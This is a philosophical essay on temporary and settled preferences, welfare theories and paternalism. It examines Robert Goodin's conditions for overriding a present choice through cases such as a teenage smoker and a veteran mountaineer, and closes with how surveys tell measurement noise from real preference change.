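# Temporary and Settled Preferences: When a Person's Later Interests May Override a Present Choice

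## Preferences, welfare and change over time

A seventeen-year-old wants to smoke. Her friends do it, she likes how it looks, and she does not think about illness in middle age. At forty she will probably wish she had never started. Anyone who wants to do what is good for her, whether a parent, a shopkeeper or a government, has to decide whether her view at seventeen or her view at forty should count. They also have to ask whether they are the right people to act on it. A stranger may be correct that she will regret smoking and still have no right to take the cigarettes from her.

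A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. A temporary preference is likely to fade or reverse soon without new information, while a settled preference persists over time and across changes of mood and circumstance. The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed that the state may sometimes intervene when a choice expresses a temporary preference rather than a settled one. Whether he was right depends partly on what makes a person's life go well and partly on how and why her preferences change.

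### Welfare as getting what one prefers

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) follows Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire satisfaction views and objective list views. The preference-satisfaction view is a desire theory, on which a life goes better for a person the more her preferences are satisfied.

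Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, states the usual preference account of well-being in two principles. Something is good for a person exactly when she wants it, and one thing is better for her than another exactly when she prefers it to the other. Both principles concern only what she wants for its own sake. Bykvist revises the first principle because someone who wants not to have a headache may simply prefer no headache to a headache, and it would be odd to count every hour without one as a positive good in her life. He replaces wanting with favouring, which means having a positive attitude to the thing itself.

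A preference is satisfied, in this sense, when what the person prefers comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will ever know that they are. Their happiness satisfies that preference even if he never finds out.

The view is attractive because nobody else has to know what a good life is for a person. Her own ranking determines that, provided that she has only one. Economists long found this easy to assume. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) recounts that many microeconomists believed human preferences ultimately do not change, and that modelling such changes would be mathematically counterproductive anyway.

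When preferences change, the principle about betterness has no fixed ranking to work from. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another of Bykvist's characters would prefer being single if married and being married if single. For each of them, which life is better depends on which one they are already leading. The smoker has the same difficulty within a single life, because the cigarettes are worth having by her ranking at seventeen but not by her ranking at forty. How to score a life across such a change is a hard problem, and the preference view does not include a solution.

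Bykvist doubts that it helps much to count only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the facts. What she would want with full information still depends on her character, which is one of the things that differ between the fiddler and the don. He grants that the restriction works for desires that are conditional on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still favour it once married, and he drops the idea on learning that he would not. Personal ideals are not conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. The girl's wish to smoke is presumably conditional, at least as regards later years, since hardly anyone wants to be smoking at thirty whether or not she still likes it then. If at forty she wants never to have smoked, that wish may well express an ideal.

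Measuring welfare by pleasure reduces the problem. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, the value of a pleasure depends on its duration and intensity. A hedonist can therefore add up the smoker's enjoyment and subtract her later suffering without choosing between her rankings. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* raises the familiar difficulty that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share any one sensation. One response is to define pleasures as experiences that a person wants to continue, but this makes the measure depend on her wants again. If at forty she is disgusted by evenings she enjoyed at seventeen, a hedonist who accepts this definition must explain why only her attitude at the time counts.

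According to an objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. If health is one of them, smoking harms the girl both at seventeen and at forty. But changing preferences still cause some difficulty. T. M. Scanlon's account of what matters in a life includes success in one's rational aims, and aims change. Other theorists hold that a worthwhile life is good for a person only if she endorses it. Bykvist points out that if marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, these theorists may let her preference break the tie, and they then need to know which of her preferences counts.

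### When a preference is held and what it is about

The smoker's preferences are easier to compare if we separate when she holds each one from the time it is about. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002), who developed a form of utilitarianism based on satisfying preferences, used three labels to draw this distinction.

A now-for-now preference is about the moment when the person has it. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Då-För-Nu Preferenser och Preferensutilitarism* (1999) gives the example of a thirsty man who wants a glass of water. A now-for-then preference is one that a person has today about a later time, such as wanting his doctor to tell him the truth about his health at tomorrow's appointment. A then-for-then preference is one that he will have at that later time, about that time. At the appointment, he may have lost his nerve and want comfort instead.

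The girl's wish for a cigarette this evening is a now-for-now preference. Her lack of interest in how healthy her lungs will be at forty is a now-for-then attitude, and her wish at forty to climb the stairs without stopping will be then-for-then. Her regret fits none of Hare's labels because it is a preference about the past. Rønnow-Rasmussen adds a class for such preferences and gives the example of a man who wishes today that he had not spent all his money on the lottery yesterday. The addition matters because someone could give full weight to the woman's wish for healthy lungs while denying that her regret counts against what she did at seventeen.

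It is also unclear how a preference-utilitarian should treat a preference that its owner has given up. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who does not mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister used to oppose the sale strongly and now mildly favours it. If Tom considers only the strength of her preferences, he should keep the house, satisfying a wish she no longer has and frustrating her current one. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds that result counter-intuitive. Giving past preferences no weight at all is also problematic, because deathbed wishes would then count for nothing.

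How long a person holds a preference raises a similar puzzle. Hare gave weight to the strength of a preference and to the number of people who share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* argues that duration should then count as well, since it seems arbitrary to count a preference twice when two people have it for a day but only once when one person has it for two days. Strangely, a wish that someone held for decades could then outweigh what she wants when she acts, even if she has since abandoned it. Anyone who favours settled preferences simply because they last must accept that result or explain how to avoid it. Counting years would favour the smoker's later view, which she may hold for half her life, but it would also hold a sixty-year-old to the religion she left at fifty-five.

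### How wants shift

Hunger, anger and tiredness change what a person wants temporarily, for an hour or an evening. These changes are easy to confuse with impatience. *Exploring arbitrariness objections to time biases* explains that someone who wants dessert now because she is hungry, and does not expect to be as hungry tomorrow, only looks biased towards the present, since her preference depends on how hungry she is rather than on when she eats.

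Present bias, by contrast, is the tendency to give what happens now extra weight over everything later. It can cause a preference reversal, in which a person prefers one option in advance and the other when the time comes to choose. Suppose a man counts today's money in full and all later money at 80 per cent. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, he values the larger sum at $88 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in a year or $110 a day after that, he values them at $80 and $88 and chooses to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up he will want to switch, although neither his tastes nor his rule for discounting the future has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions that economists explain in this way why people save too little for retirement and then regret it. Smoking a cigarette has the same structure, since the reward is immediate and the harm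 is decades away.

A person's preferences may also change because she has learned something. The girl might lose interest in smoking when she finds out how hard it is to stop. Her deeper aims may not have changed, and her earlier preference was not temporary in the defined sense, since it might have lasted for years if she hadn't found this out.

The remaining shifts are true preference changes, which are lasting changes in what a person wants. People adapt to their circumstances, so a woman shut out of the trade she hoped to enter may stop wanting to enter it. Other people can't easily tell whether she has accepted this or merely given up, and Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, warns against assuming that marginalised people's preferences are merely adaptive and that others may therefore ignore them. Tastes also change gradually, and someone who loved crowded cities may be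 unable to name the year they began to want a garden. Some experiences, such as having a child or a religious conversion, can transform a person's values. Bykvist's move to Sweden is a milder example.

Which of the two standards to use seems to depend partly on why a person's preferences changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of how people choose what to find out before a decision, suggests that her original preferences are the better measure of her welfare if the change comes from succumbing to temptation, and her new ones are better if it comes from falling ill or becoming a parent. This is plausible for those cases but harder to apply to smoking. By twenty-five the girl's wish to smoke may be strong and lasting, and the cigarettes themselves will have helped to produce it, so the change involves both temptation and altered circumstances. Her regret at forty is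 equally hard to classify, since it could come from new knowledge, new values, or simply the fact that she still has a cough when the pleasure is over.

### Settled and considered

A considered preference is one that a person holds after informed and calm reflection. Whether a preference is considered does not determine how long it lasts.

A temporary preference can still be carefully considered. A new father might turn down a promotion after going through the figures, talking to his wife and thinking about it for a week, because he would rather spend these few months at home than get ahead. He fully expects to want the opposite within a year. Settled preferences, meanwhile, may never have been considered at all, as with a man who has salted his food before tasting it every day for forty years without asking himself why. For a more serious example, *Recognising the importance of preference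 change* (2022) notes that people can have racist or sexist instincts they would rather not have. Such an instinct may last a lifetime even if the person would reject it after a few minutes of honest reflection.

The standard for reflection is open to dispute. Many writers identify a person's interests with the preferences she would have if she were fully informed, rational, free of pressure and given enough time to think. *Recognising the importance of preference change* objects that these requirements are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, so the definition has to include the person's own views on how to form them. Richard Arneson, whom Begon quotes, observes that someone's settled values may include a disposition to decide impetuously and a dislike of careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in discussing Hare, raises the practical doubt that anyone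 could determine what a person would want if indefinitely informed, and finds that the idea gives paternalism an indefinite scope.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the person interfering does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. A restaurant smoking ban meant to protect waiters does not meet the last condition. Banning cigarette manufacturing to protect smokers does, even though the law restrains the manufacturers rather than the smokers.

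Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, while hard paternalism interferes with voluntary ones too. The standard illustration is John Stuart Mill's man who is about to walk across a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, and will let him go if he does, whereas a hard paternalist may still hold him back. Joel Feinberg, who developed the soft position, treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. On his view, as Begon summarises it, a choice is not sufficiently voluntary if the person is coerced, lacks relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, reasons badly or has not thought the decision through.

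Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct only a person's means or her ends as well. If a driver values safety above convenience, making him wear a seatbelt serves an end he already has. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet when she really does value the wind in her hair above safety overrides her end. Some writers use "soft" and "hard" for this contrast, which confuses it with a separate distinction, since soft and hard paternalism can each interfere with means or ends. Restraining a man who, in a fit of despair, wants to die interferes with his end, but it is soft paternalism if his state leaves real doubt about whether the choice is his own.

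Temporary preferences are hard to place in this scheme. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, defending some paternalism against Mill in the 1960s, pointed to "transitory desires" alongside inner compulsion, manipulation by others and inattention to consequences. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012), a survey of the debate, describes all of these as obstacles to fully voluntary choice. If that is right, overriding a passing wish can count as soft paternalism. The new father is difficult to fit into that reading because, although his wish will pass, he is informed, calm and under no pressure, and he has thought the matter through. Forcing the promotion on him for his own good would be hard paternalism, even if he was soon glad of it.

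The smoker's age also complicates her case. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on those who resist paternalism when the person is a child. The smoker is seventeen, a year below the age of adulthood in many countries, and her wish to smoke may be no better informed or longer lasting at eighteen.

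## Goodin's test for overriding a present choice

Goodin defends paternalism using the preference view of welfare. He is a utilitarian who thinks governments should give people what they prefer, and he argues that this sometimes means stopping them from doing what they choose. He laid the groundwork in *Laundering preferences* (1986), wrote a book about tobacco, *No Smoking* (1989), and attacked a common argument against paternalism in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (1990). His test for overriding a choice comes from the article *Permissible Paternalism: In Defence of the Nanny State* (1991).

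Goodin's argument depends on the difference between what people choose and what they prefer. When a man lights a cigarette, his choice is some evidence that he prefers smoking to not smoking. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), which reprints the essays of 1986 and 1990, Goodin argues that such evidence can be bad. He cites the World Health Organization's definition of addiction as trying to stop using a substance and being unable to. If the man has tried and failed to give up, Goodin takes those attempts as a better guide to his deeper preference than the cigarette. Choices can also differ from preferences without addiction. People dodge the taxes that pay for roads and dams, although they would rather that everyone paid, including themselves, than that nobody paid and the roads weren't built. An official who judged only by the dodging would wrongly conclude that they did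 not want roads.

### Is each person the best judge?

The usual reply is that each person is the best judge of her own interests, so nobody else should question her choices. Goodin divides this reply into four claims and accepts only the weakest.

The boldest claim is that she is the only judge of her interests. They are whatever she says they are, and other people can at most predict what she will say. Defenders of this claim point out that nobody else has access to her mind. Goodin answers that people talk about their interests in order to justify demands to one another. "I want it" is only a demand, whereas "it is in my interests" offers a reason, and a reason is no use unless the listener can assess it. But a listener who can assess the reason could often have worked it out without being told. Anyone who knows how much hiking matters to the philosopher Jack Smart can conclude, before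 he says so, that easy access to open country is in his interests.

Even if others can judge a person's interests, there are two further arguments that they should not act on their judgement. The first is that she should decide because she alone will suffer if she is wrong. Goodin replies that other people often suffer too. A driver who misjudges the gap when overtaking a tractor, for example, also injures the people in the oncoming car. He does accept that compulsion is a poor way to secure a limited class of goods. Locke argued that compulsory worship cannot save anyone who does not sincerely believe, and Goodin thinks friendship is similar, because making up with someone on your mother's orders is a poor basis for it. The second argument is that judging her interests is her own responsibility. Goodin cites psychological evidence that people will accept a worse outcome to escape blame for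 a bad one, so holding her responsible may distort her choices. He adds that autonomy and self-respect may be reasons to let a person judge her own interests, but not to make her do so.

This leaves the generalisation that a person usually judges her own interests more accurately than anyone else does. Goodin describes three kinds of exception. Weak-willed people who fail to pursue an interest may persuade themselves that they never had it. People also misjudge probabilities, particularly by assuming that they will never have an accident or fall ill. And they are poor judges of their interests in the distant future. Goodin thinks officials can do better in these cases because they are not under the same psychological pressures. They have no personal failure of will to excuse, they deal with populations rather than single lives, and public institutions outlive the people they serve.

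If this is right, officials are sometimes entitled to consider the preferences behind a person's choice, but they still need to know which preferences to look for.

### Laundering preferences

Goodin first approached that problem through nasty preferences. A utilitarian who counts every preference has to count the sadist's. The standard remedy is to give potential victims rights, which rule out certain results whatever the total. Goodin prefers to remove some preferences before adding them up. He calls this laundering and looks for grounds for it in the preferences of the person concerned.

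Some of these grounds apply to people who harm only themselves. A person may have chosen without full information, or without knowing what she will later want. She may have an explicit preference about her preferences, such as a wish not to crave cigarettes. A preference may also be implicit in her other preferences. Goodin illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in which a driver fully understands the risks of the road but still refuses to fasten his seat belt. Dworkin suggests that everyone needs health to pursue his own good, whatever that good is, and that the driver's refusal will turn out to be inconsistent with his plans and commitments.

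Goodin claims that laundering never replaces a person's values with the government's. *Future Imperfect*, a paper on behavioural economics, calls such replacement ends-related paternalism. Goodin's officials are supposed to override one of a person's preferences only for the sake of another that is also hers. The conditions he sets are the easiest way to see whether officials can follow this rule.

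### The threshold and the four conditions

Goodin believes the state should intervene only if the stakes are high or the decision is more or less irreversible, according to Buckmaster's (2011) post for the Australian Parliamentary Library, *The 'nanny state' and freedom of choice*. Goodin's example is the decision to start taking an addictive drug. A government that stopped someone from ordering a second dessert would fail this part of the test, even if he would later have regretted eating it.

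The preferences behind the choice must then be relevant, settled, preferred by the person herself, and her own. According to an Oxford University Press self-quiz on *Permissible Paternalism*, the government should refrain from interfering *only if* the preferences on which a person acts meet these four conditions. A choice that fails any one of them therefore loses its protection. But officials may step in only if, as Buckmaster explains, they can also respect the person's preferences better than she would by acting on her choice.

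A preference may be real but irrelevant to the decision. Buckmaster describes gamblers on low incomes who want to gamble but also want to stay out of poverty. If they gamble because they have misunderstood the facts, perhaps under the influence of advertising, their wish to gamble is a "surface" preference that undermines a deeper one. Only the deeper preference is relevant to what they are really deciding.

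Goodin's reasons for giving less deference to unsettled, or temporary, preferences are clearest in what he writes about the distant future. People find it hard to picture themselves vividly as old or injured, and Goodin thinks they are particularly bad at anticipating how their own preferences will change. He also thinks that many of them irrationally favour present interests over future ones, which is a separate fault. Suppose a boy wants his girlfriend's name tattooed on his neck. He may believe that he will always want it there, in which case he has probably made a bad prediction. Or he may know that he won't and not care. Telling him what usually becomes of such tattoos might help in the first case, but not in the second.

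It is not obvious why stopping the boy would respect his preferences, since he wants the tattoo. The man of forty with the name on his neck will have a view, but he does not exist yet. Goodin considers a reply based on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity: if someone cannot identify with the pensioner she will become, perhaps the pensioner is not really her, and she cannot be blamed for misjudging her own interests. He answers that she would then have no authority to judge the pensioner's interests either. This is a good answer to a libertarian, but it does not show that stopping the boy respects the boy's own preferences. If the man of forty is someone else, officials who protect him from the boy are not acting paternalistically at all. If he is the same person, his wishes and the boy's both count, and Goodin has not yet shown that the man's should override the boy's.

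A delay best suits an unsettled preference. Officials who worry that the boy's wish will pass have reason to hold him back only until it passes or proves lasting. Feinberg's soft paternalism also allows temporary intervention, as Arneson reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980). A minimum age for buying cigarettes is such a delay, because it ends when the person reaches that age. A permanent ban, which Grill and Voigt defend in *The case for banning cigarettes* (2015), needs further justification because it would also stop a sixty-year-old whose liking for cigarettes settled decades ago.

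The next condition is that the person prefers to have the preference she acts on. Many smokers want a cigarette but wish they didn't. If the government makes smoking more expensive or less convenient, it helps them follow the preference they would rather have. In Goodin's words, quoted by Buckmaster, "we are only respecting people's own priorities".

The requirement that a preference be preferred, meaning that the person wants to have it, is easy to confuse with the requirement that it be settled. A smoker who wants to quit has two conflicting attitudes at once, and officials can learn about both by asking her. An unsettled preference conflicts with something the person will want later, and asking her about it now may produce only a confident wrong answer. A preference can also meet one requirement without the other. If a woman has craved cigarettes every day for twenty years and hated the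 craving for nineteen of them, her wish to smoke is settled, but she would rather not have it. A seventeen-year-old who likes the look of smoking may be happy to want cigarettes, although her wish could be gone by next summer.

Goodin admits that if preferences differed only in strength, nothing would favour the wish to quit over a stronger craving. He suggests that a person's preferences about her preferences are tied to her self-image and self-respect, or that what she values is different in kind from what happens to motivate her. Either suggestion would explain why a weak resolution can outrank a strong urge. Both also move him away from the simple idea that welfare consists in satisfying whatever preferences a person has.

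The last condition is that the preference be the person's own. Someone who smokes because an advertisement deceived her, or because her boyfriend sneers when she refuses, likely fails it. The condition is workable if it excludes preferences that come from deception or pressure, but no one could meet it if it excluded every preference that other people helped to form. A man who loves hymns because his mother sang them has a preference of his own, at least once he has held it for a long time.

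### The smoker and the mountaineer

The girl's choice to smoke at seventeen meets the threshold if we treat it as taking up a habit, because the possible harm is very serious and many people cannot reverse the decision once they are addicted. If she wanted only a single cigarette at a party, a government concerned only with that cigarette would have no case for overriding her choice. This distinction is hard to apply because people take up the habit gradually, one cigarette at a time.

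Her preference probably fails the condition of relevance. She wants to look a certain way in front of her friends, and the cigarettes may achieve that. But she presumably also wants not to be ill at fifty, and she either hasn't connected this with smoking or assumes she won't get ill. Her preference isn't settled either, since it rests mostly on a group of friends and an idea of what looks good. It does meet the condition of being preferred, because she is happy to have it. Whether it is her own depends on how her friends influence her. If she merely admires them, it probably is, but if they would drop her for refusing, the answer is less clear.

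Twenty years later, the results may be almost reversed. By then she knows the risks and has wanted cigarettes daily for most of her life. If she has also tried repeatedly to stop, her preference for smoking fails the test because she does not prefer to have it. The main reason to have a separate condition about settled preferences is that considering only smokers who want to quit would miss the case for intervening before she starts.

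Consider a woman of fifty who has climbed mountains since she was twelve. She knows the accident figures, has been to the funerals of friends, and is planning another winter ascent. The stakes are as high as they could be and death is irreversible, so the threshold does not protect her from interference, but the state should still leave her alone because of the four conditions. She is making no factual mistake, her taste has lasted almost forty years, and she is glad to have it. Her father may have taken her on her first climb, but she has kept climbing by her own choice.

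Dworkin's argument about the seat belt threatens this result. If anyone needs health for her other plans, an official could say that the mountaineer, who may have grandchildren and a half-finished book, has an implicit preference for staying off the mountain. Goodin can reply that an implicit preference overrides an explicit one only if it is logically more central. The driver's dislike of his belt matters little compared with everything he needs his health for, but the mountaineer may want her health largely so that she can climb. That seems right, but an official applying the test would have to decide what is central to a stranger's life, and one who has never wanted to climb could easily get this wrong.

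### Whether this is still soft paternalism

If Goodin's test overrides only choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, it is soft paternalism, and he can avoid most of the traditional arguments against paternalism. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists several standard objections to hard paternalism, including the slippery slope argument and the claims that each person is the best judge of her own interests and that making choices helps a person develop.

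The test is mostly soft in this sense. A person whose preference is not relevant because she has her facts wrong is not choosing with full understanding. An addict who cannot stop is under some compulsion, and someone whose friends have bullied her into smoking is under pressure. But an unsettled preference may involve none of these, as with the new father who turned down a promotion for a few months at home. Anyone who overrode his choice would have to answer the objections that Pope lists.

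His choice may fall below the threshold for interference, since a missed promotion is neither a catastrophe nor always final. But that is the wrong reason to leave it alone, because it would deserve respect even if the job would never come up again. He has already considered his later wish and decided that it matters less to him than the months at home. The boy in the tattoo parlour, if he believes that he will love the same girl for ever, has not considered that he may later want something else. Goodin could amend the condition so that an unsettled preference loses its protection only if the person has failed to consider the likely change. This would bring the whole test within soft paternalism, but it would also mean that the real defect was ignorance about the future and that the preference's short life was only a sign of it.

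### Objections

The amendment also helps with the objection that a preference does not gain authority by lasting. Some prejudices last a lifetime, and a person may see something important clearly for only one evening. Goodin has a good reply about the prejudices, because being settled is only one of his conditions. A man who has refused to see doctors for fifty years because he believes they poison people has a settled preference, but it rests on a false belief, so it fails the condition of relevance.

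Brief insights are harder for Goodin to handle. Suppose a man who has witnessed a murder decides one night to testify against a gang. He knows he will be frightened by morning and wants to sign his statement before he loses his nerve. The stakes are high, the decision is hard to reverse, and his preference is unsettled. If the police make him wait for his own good, he will decide while frightened, so the delay favors his later preference. Goodin's best reply is that officials must still serve the witness's preferences better than he would himself. If the witness does not want to be ruled by his fear, sending him home does not serve those preferences. But then his own view of his fear is what protects him, and how long his courage lasts is irrelevant.

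Addiction creates the opposite difficulty, because it can make a harmful preference last. If officials wait for the girl's wish to settle, she may become addicted in the meantime, which is a good reason to intervene early. Goodin thinks that smokers' failed attempts to stop should guide officials who are considering how to discourage future generations from starting. In surveys, most smokers say they regret having started. The condition that a preference be preferred will cover current smokers who want to quit, but not a contented smoker of sixty who knows the risks and has never tried to stop.

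Goodin might answer that a smoker who says she is content is deceiving herself. He thinks that people who cannot bring themselves to pursue an interest often revise their judgement to fit their behaviour, and some smokers surely do. But if officials treat a smoker's regret as evidence that she really wants to stop, and her contentment as evidence that she has stopped admitting it, nothing she says could count against their view. They would need some independent sign, such as earlier attempts to quit. Without one, a defender of Goodin ought to accept that the test should protect her choice to smoke.

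His confidence in officials is a weaker part of the argument. Officials are free of the girl's biases and may know that most seventeen-year-old smokers will wish they had not started, but they don't know whether she will, and a law applies to all of them alike. A seat-belt law protects the great majority of drivers, but a driver whose car plunges into water is more likely to drown if he is belted in. Officials also have interests of their own. Governments collect cigarette taxes, and industries put pressure on them. Buckmaster recounts that in 2011 tobacco companies ran a national media campaign against Australia's plan for plain packaging.

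Goodin relies on elections to remove representatives who stray too far from the public's long-term interests, and he points out that voters do support public works that will benefit people only after those voters are dead. He admits that accountability works imperfectly, and sensibly says that officials should leave a matter to individuals when the officials' own limitations make them worse judges of it. These safeguards do little for the girl, who is too young to vote in most countries and so cannot remove the people who claim to know what she will want. Goodin's argument is most convincing when later regret is very widespread and the intervention imposes little on people who would not have regretted their choice. A minimum age for buying tobacco meets this standard fairly well, but having officials decide case by case whether somebody's new religion is likely to last would meet it very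 badly.

Mill's objection concerns more than knowledge. He thought people generally know their own business best, and Goodin quotes his remark that "each man is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". Goodin treats this as a generalisation with exceptions, and his exceptions are persuasive. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and that a person's own way of arranging her life has value because it is her own. So someone could agree that officials would choose better for her and still want to choose for herself.

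In his earlier argument about responsibility, Goodin showed that respect for autonomy does not justify forcing people to judge their own interests if they would rather leave that to others. This helps less here than it seems to, because it does not show that anyone may take the judgement away from people who want to keep it. His point about learning is better. Liberals expect people to learn from their mistakes, but Goodin sees no reason to think they will in the circumstances he describes. A smoker, for example, may learn from her mistake too late to benefit.

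Goodin can also say that his threshold leaves people nearly all of life to practice making choices, and that a person who has to wait a year still makes the decision at the end of it. He and Mill may have little left to dispute about the girl, since Mill did not extend his principle to children. They disagree more sharply about a man of thirty-five who takes up smoking after his divorce, fully informed and fairly sure that he will stop when he feels better. Mill would leave him alone, but under Goodin's conditions as they stand, the man's preference is unsettled and the state has no duty to refrain from interfering. Mill's position seems stronger here, unless the man has badly underestimated how hard it will be to stop.

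### Shaping preferences instead of serving them

In the cases so far, the state chooses among preferences that a person has or will have. Much of tobacco policy tries instead to keep people from wanting to smoke in the first place. An anti-smoking campaign in schools, for example, aims to bring up children who never want to smoke, and if it works, they will have no desire to smoke for the state to override.

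Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, argues that defences like Goodin's do not explain why campaigns to cultivate a preference for healthy living are acceptable. Liberal governments are supposed to be neutral between ideas of a good life, and liberals have tried to reconcile tobacco control with this neutrality by saying that it helps people achieve what they already want. But a campaign to cultivate a preference cannot be justified simply by saying that people already have it. Kniess thinks that shaping preferences can still be permissible, and sometimes morally required. Governments can remain neutral if they promote generic goods, which people value across a diverse society, and consider how future generations will form their preferences.

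The argument is strongest for children who have no view about smoking yet, because cigarette companies and older brothers will influence them even if the health department says nothing. It also exposes a gap in Goodin's test. If a government persuades a generation to dislike smoking, the dislike may be settled, and people may be glad to have it. But officials who then cite it to justify overriding someone's wish to smoke are relying on a preference they helped produce. If advertising can stop a preference from being a person's own, public campaigns presumably can too, at least when they frighten or mislead people instead of informing them.

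Kniess can avoid this circle because his case rests on the value of the goods, not on an existing preference. But it requires officials to decide what counts as a generic good. Health is about as safe a choice as they could make, yet a school promoting it could have taught the mountaineer, at twelve, that sensible people stay off mountains. She might have been just as content with her life, and would probably have lived longer.

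## Telling a passing preference from a lasting one

Under Goodin's test, officials owe less deference to a preference that isn't settled. A settled preference is one that lasts, but the choice has to be made before anyone can see whether it does. The boy in the tattoo parlour, for example, wants an answer this afternoon. Anyone who has to decide now, including the boy, must rely on signs of whether the preference will last.

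### Signs that a preference will last

One sign is how long the person has had the preference. Someone who has wanted to live by the sea for fifteen years will probably still want to next year, whereas a wish formed on holiday last week has no such history. But a long history is weak evidence if nothing has tested the preference. A woman who has planned since the age of eight to become a vet, but has never spent a day in a surgery, may give up the idea after a week of watching operations.

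It also matters whether a preference comes back after it lapses. If a man has resolved to stop drinking every January for twelve years, and has been drinking again by February each time, his preference looks more settled than any one attempt suggests. He may have wanted to stop even while he drank, in which case only his behaviour lapsed. Smokers often follow this pattern. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, some 40 per cent of smokers try to stop each year and most relapse within weeks. But the wish to smoke returns just as reliably as the wish to stop, so by this test both are settled.

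Another sign of a lasting preference is that it survives changes in bodily state. If a man wants to resign only after bad nights, his friends can reasonably tell him to wait until he has slept well. But some bodily states are permanent. A woman with chronic pain may want a quiet life only because of the pain, and if the pain never leaves her, the wish will probably last for the rest of her life. What she would want without pain is then a poor guide to what she will want later.

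Finally, if a preference survives information and reflection, that is some evidence that it will last, because a preference based on a mistake will often disappear when someone corrects the mistake. But often nobody corrects it, and the preference can last for decades, as with the man who has refused to see doctors for fifty years.

When these signs disagree, it helps to ask which changes the person will go through while she lives with her choice. The would-be vet will see operations every working day, so her reaction to them is a fair test of her choice. The woman in pain will stay in pain, so we shouldn't judge her choice by how she reacts to being free of it. A snack for next Tuesday only has to suit a person that day, but a tattoo has to suit him in every mood for decades.

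### Change or a wrong answer

The obvious way to test whether a preference lasts is to ask about it twice, but the answers can differ even when the preference hasn't changed, because people sometimes misread the question or reply before they have thought. Suppose Anna always prefers tea to coffee but has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer each time someone asks. Her two answers will differ if she is right and then wrong (0.9 × 0.1) or wrong and then right (0.1 × 0.9), which gives a total probability of 0.18. In a survey of a thousand people like Anna, about 180 would appear to have changed their minds, although none of them had.

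Real changes in preference add to this figure. Let *d* be the share of people whose preference truly switches between the two interviews. People who have not switched give differing answers 18 per cent of the time, and those who have switched do so 82 per cent of the time. The overall rate of disagreement is 0.18(1 − *d*) + 0.82*d*, or 0.18 + 0.64*d*. If 30 per cent of people contradict their earlier answer, *d* is about 19 per cent. But that calculation assumes an error rate of 10 per cent, which a single repeat interview cannot confirm. The same 30 per cent would result if nobody made errors and 30 per cent of people had changed, or if errors ran at about 18 per cent and nobody had changed.

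Interviews at several intervals can help distinguish noise in people's answers from real changes in preference. Random errors do not build up, so they produce as much disagreement after a week as after ten years, whereas drifting preferences produce more disagreement as the interval grows. Suppose a survey finds 18 per cent disagreement after a week, 24 per cent after a year and 37 per cent after five years. The one-week figure is a fair estimate of the noise, and the formula implies that about 9 per cent of people had changed their preference after one year and 30 per cent after five.

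Asking each person a third time also helps distinguish errors from real change. If errors are the only reason answers differ, the odd one out is equally likely to be the first, second or third, with a 9 per cent chance of each. A lasting change rarely makes the middle answer the odd one out, because a person who has moved from tea to coffee tends to stay there. So if many more people answer tea, coffee, coffee than tea, coffee, tea, some people's preferences have probably changed.

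These methods separate noise from drift, but they can mistake a fluctuating preference for noise. If an interviewer calls at random times, a man who wants crisps before lunch and fruit afterwards will contradict himself as often after a week as after a year, even though all his answers are accurate. To detect this, the interviewer has to record his state as well as his answer. This matters even for questions unrelated to food. *Gambling on an empty stomach* (Swieten, 2023) found that hunger affected people's choices between gambles they had learned about from experience, but not between gambles described to them. A study that measured someone's appetite for risk before breakfast one year and after breakfast the next might therefore mistake an effect of hunger for a lasting change in preference.

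### Treatment near the end of life

Doctors have a practical reason to care whether a preference will last, because a patient may be unconscious by the time it matters. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies encouraging people to record their wishes in advance implicitly assume those wishes will stay the same even if their health changes.

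How stable patients appear depends partly on how researchers score them. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review of studies published after 2014, counts a patient's preferences as unstable if they change at least once during a study. Under that rule, random errors in patients' answers make them look less stable the more often researchers interview them. If patients with fixed preferences answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time, 18 per cent would show at least one change over two interviews, 27 per cent over three and 34 per cent over four. The rule also treats a patient who wavers for a week and then returns to her old view the same as one who reverses it for good. It is therefore a poor way to count patients who have come to want something different, though it is sensible for deciding how often to check an old answer.

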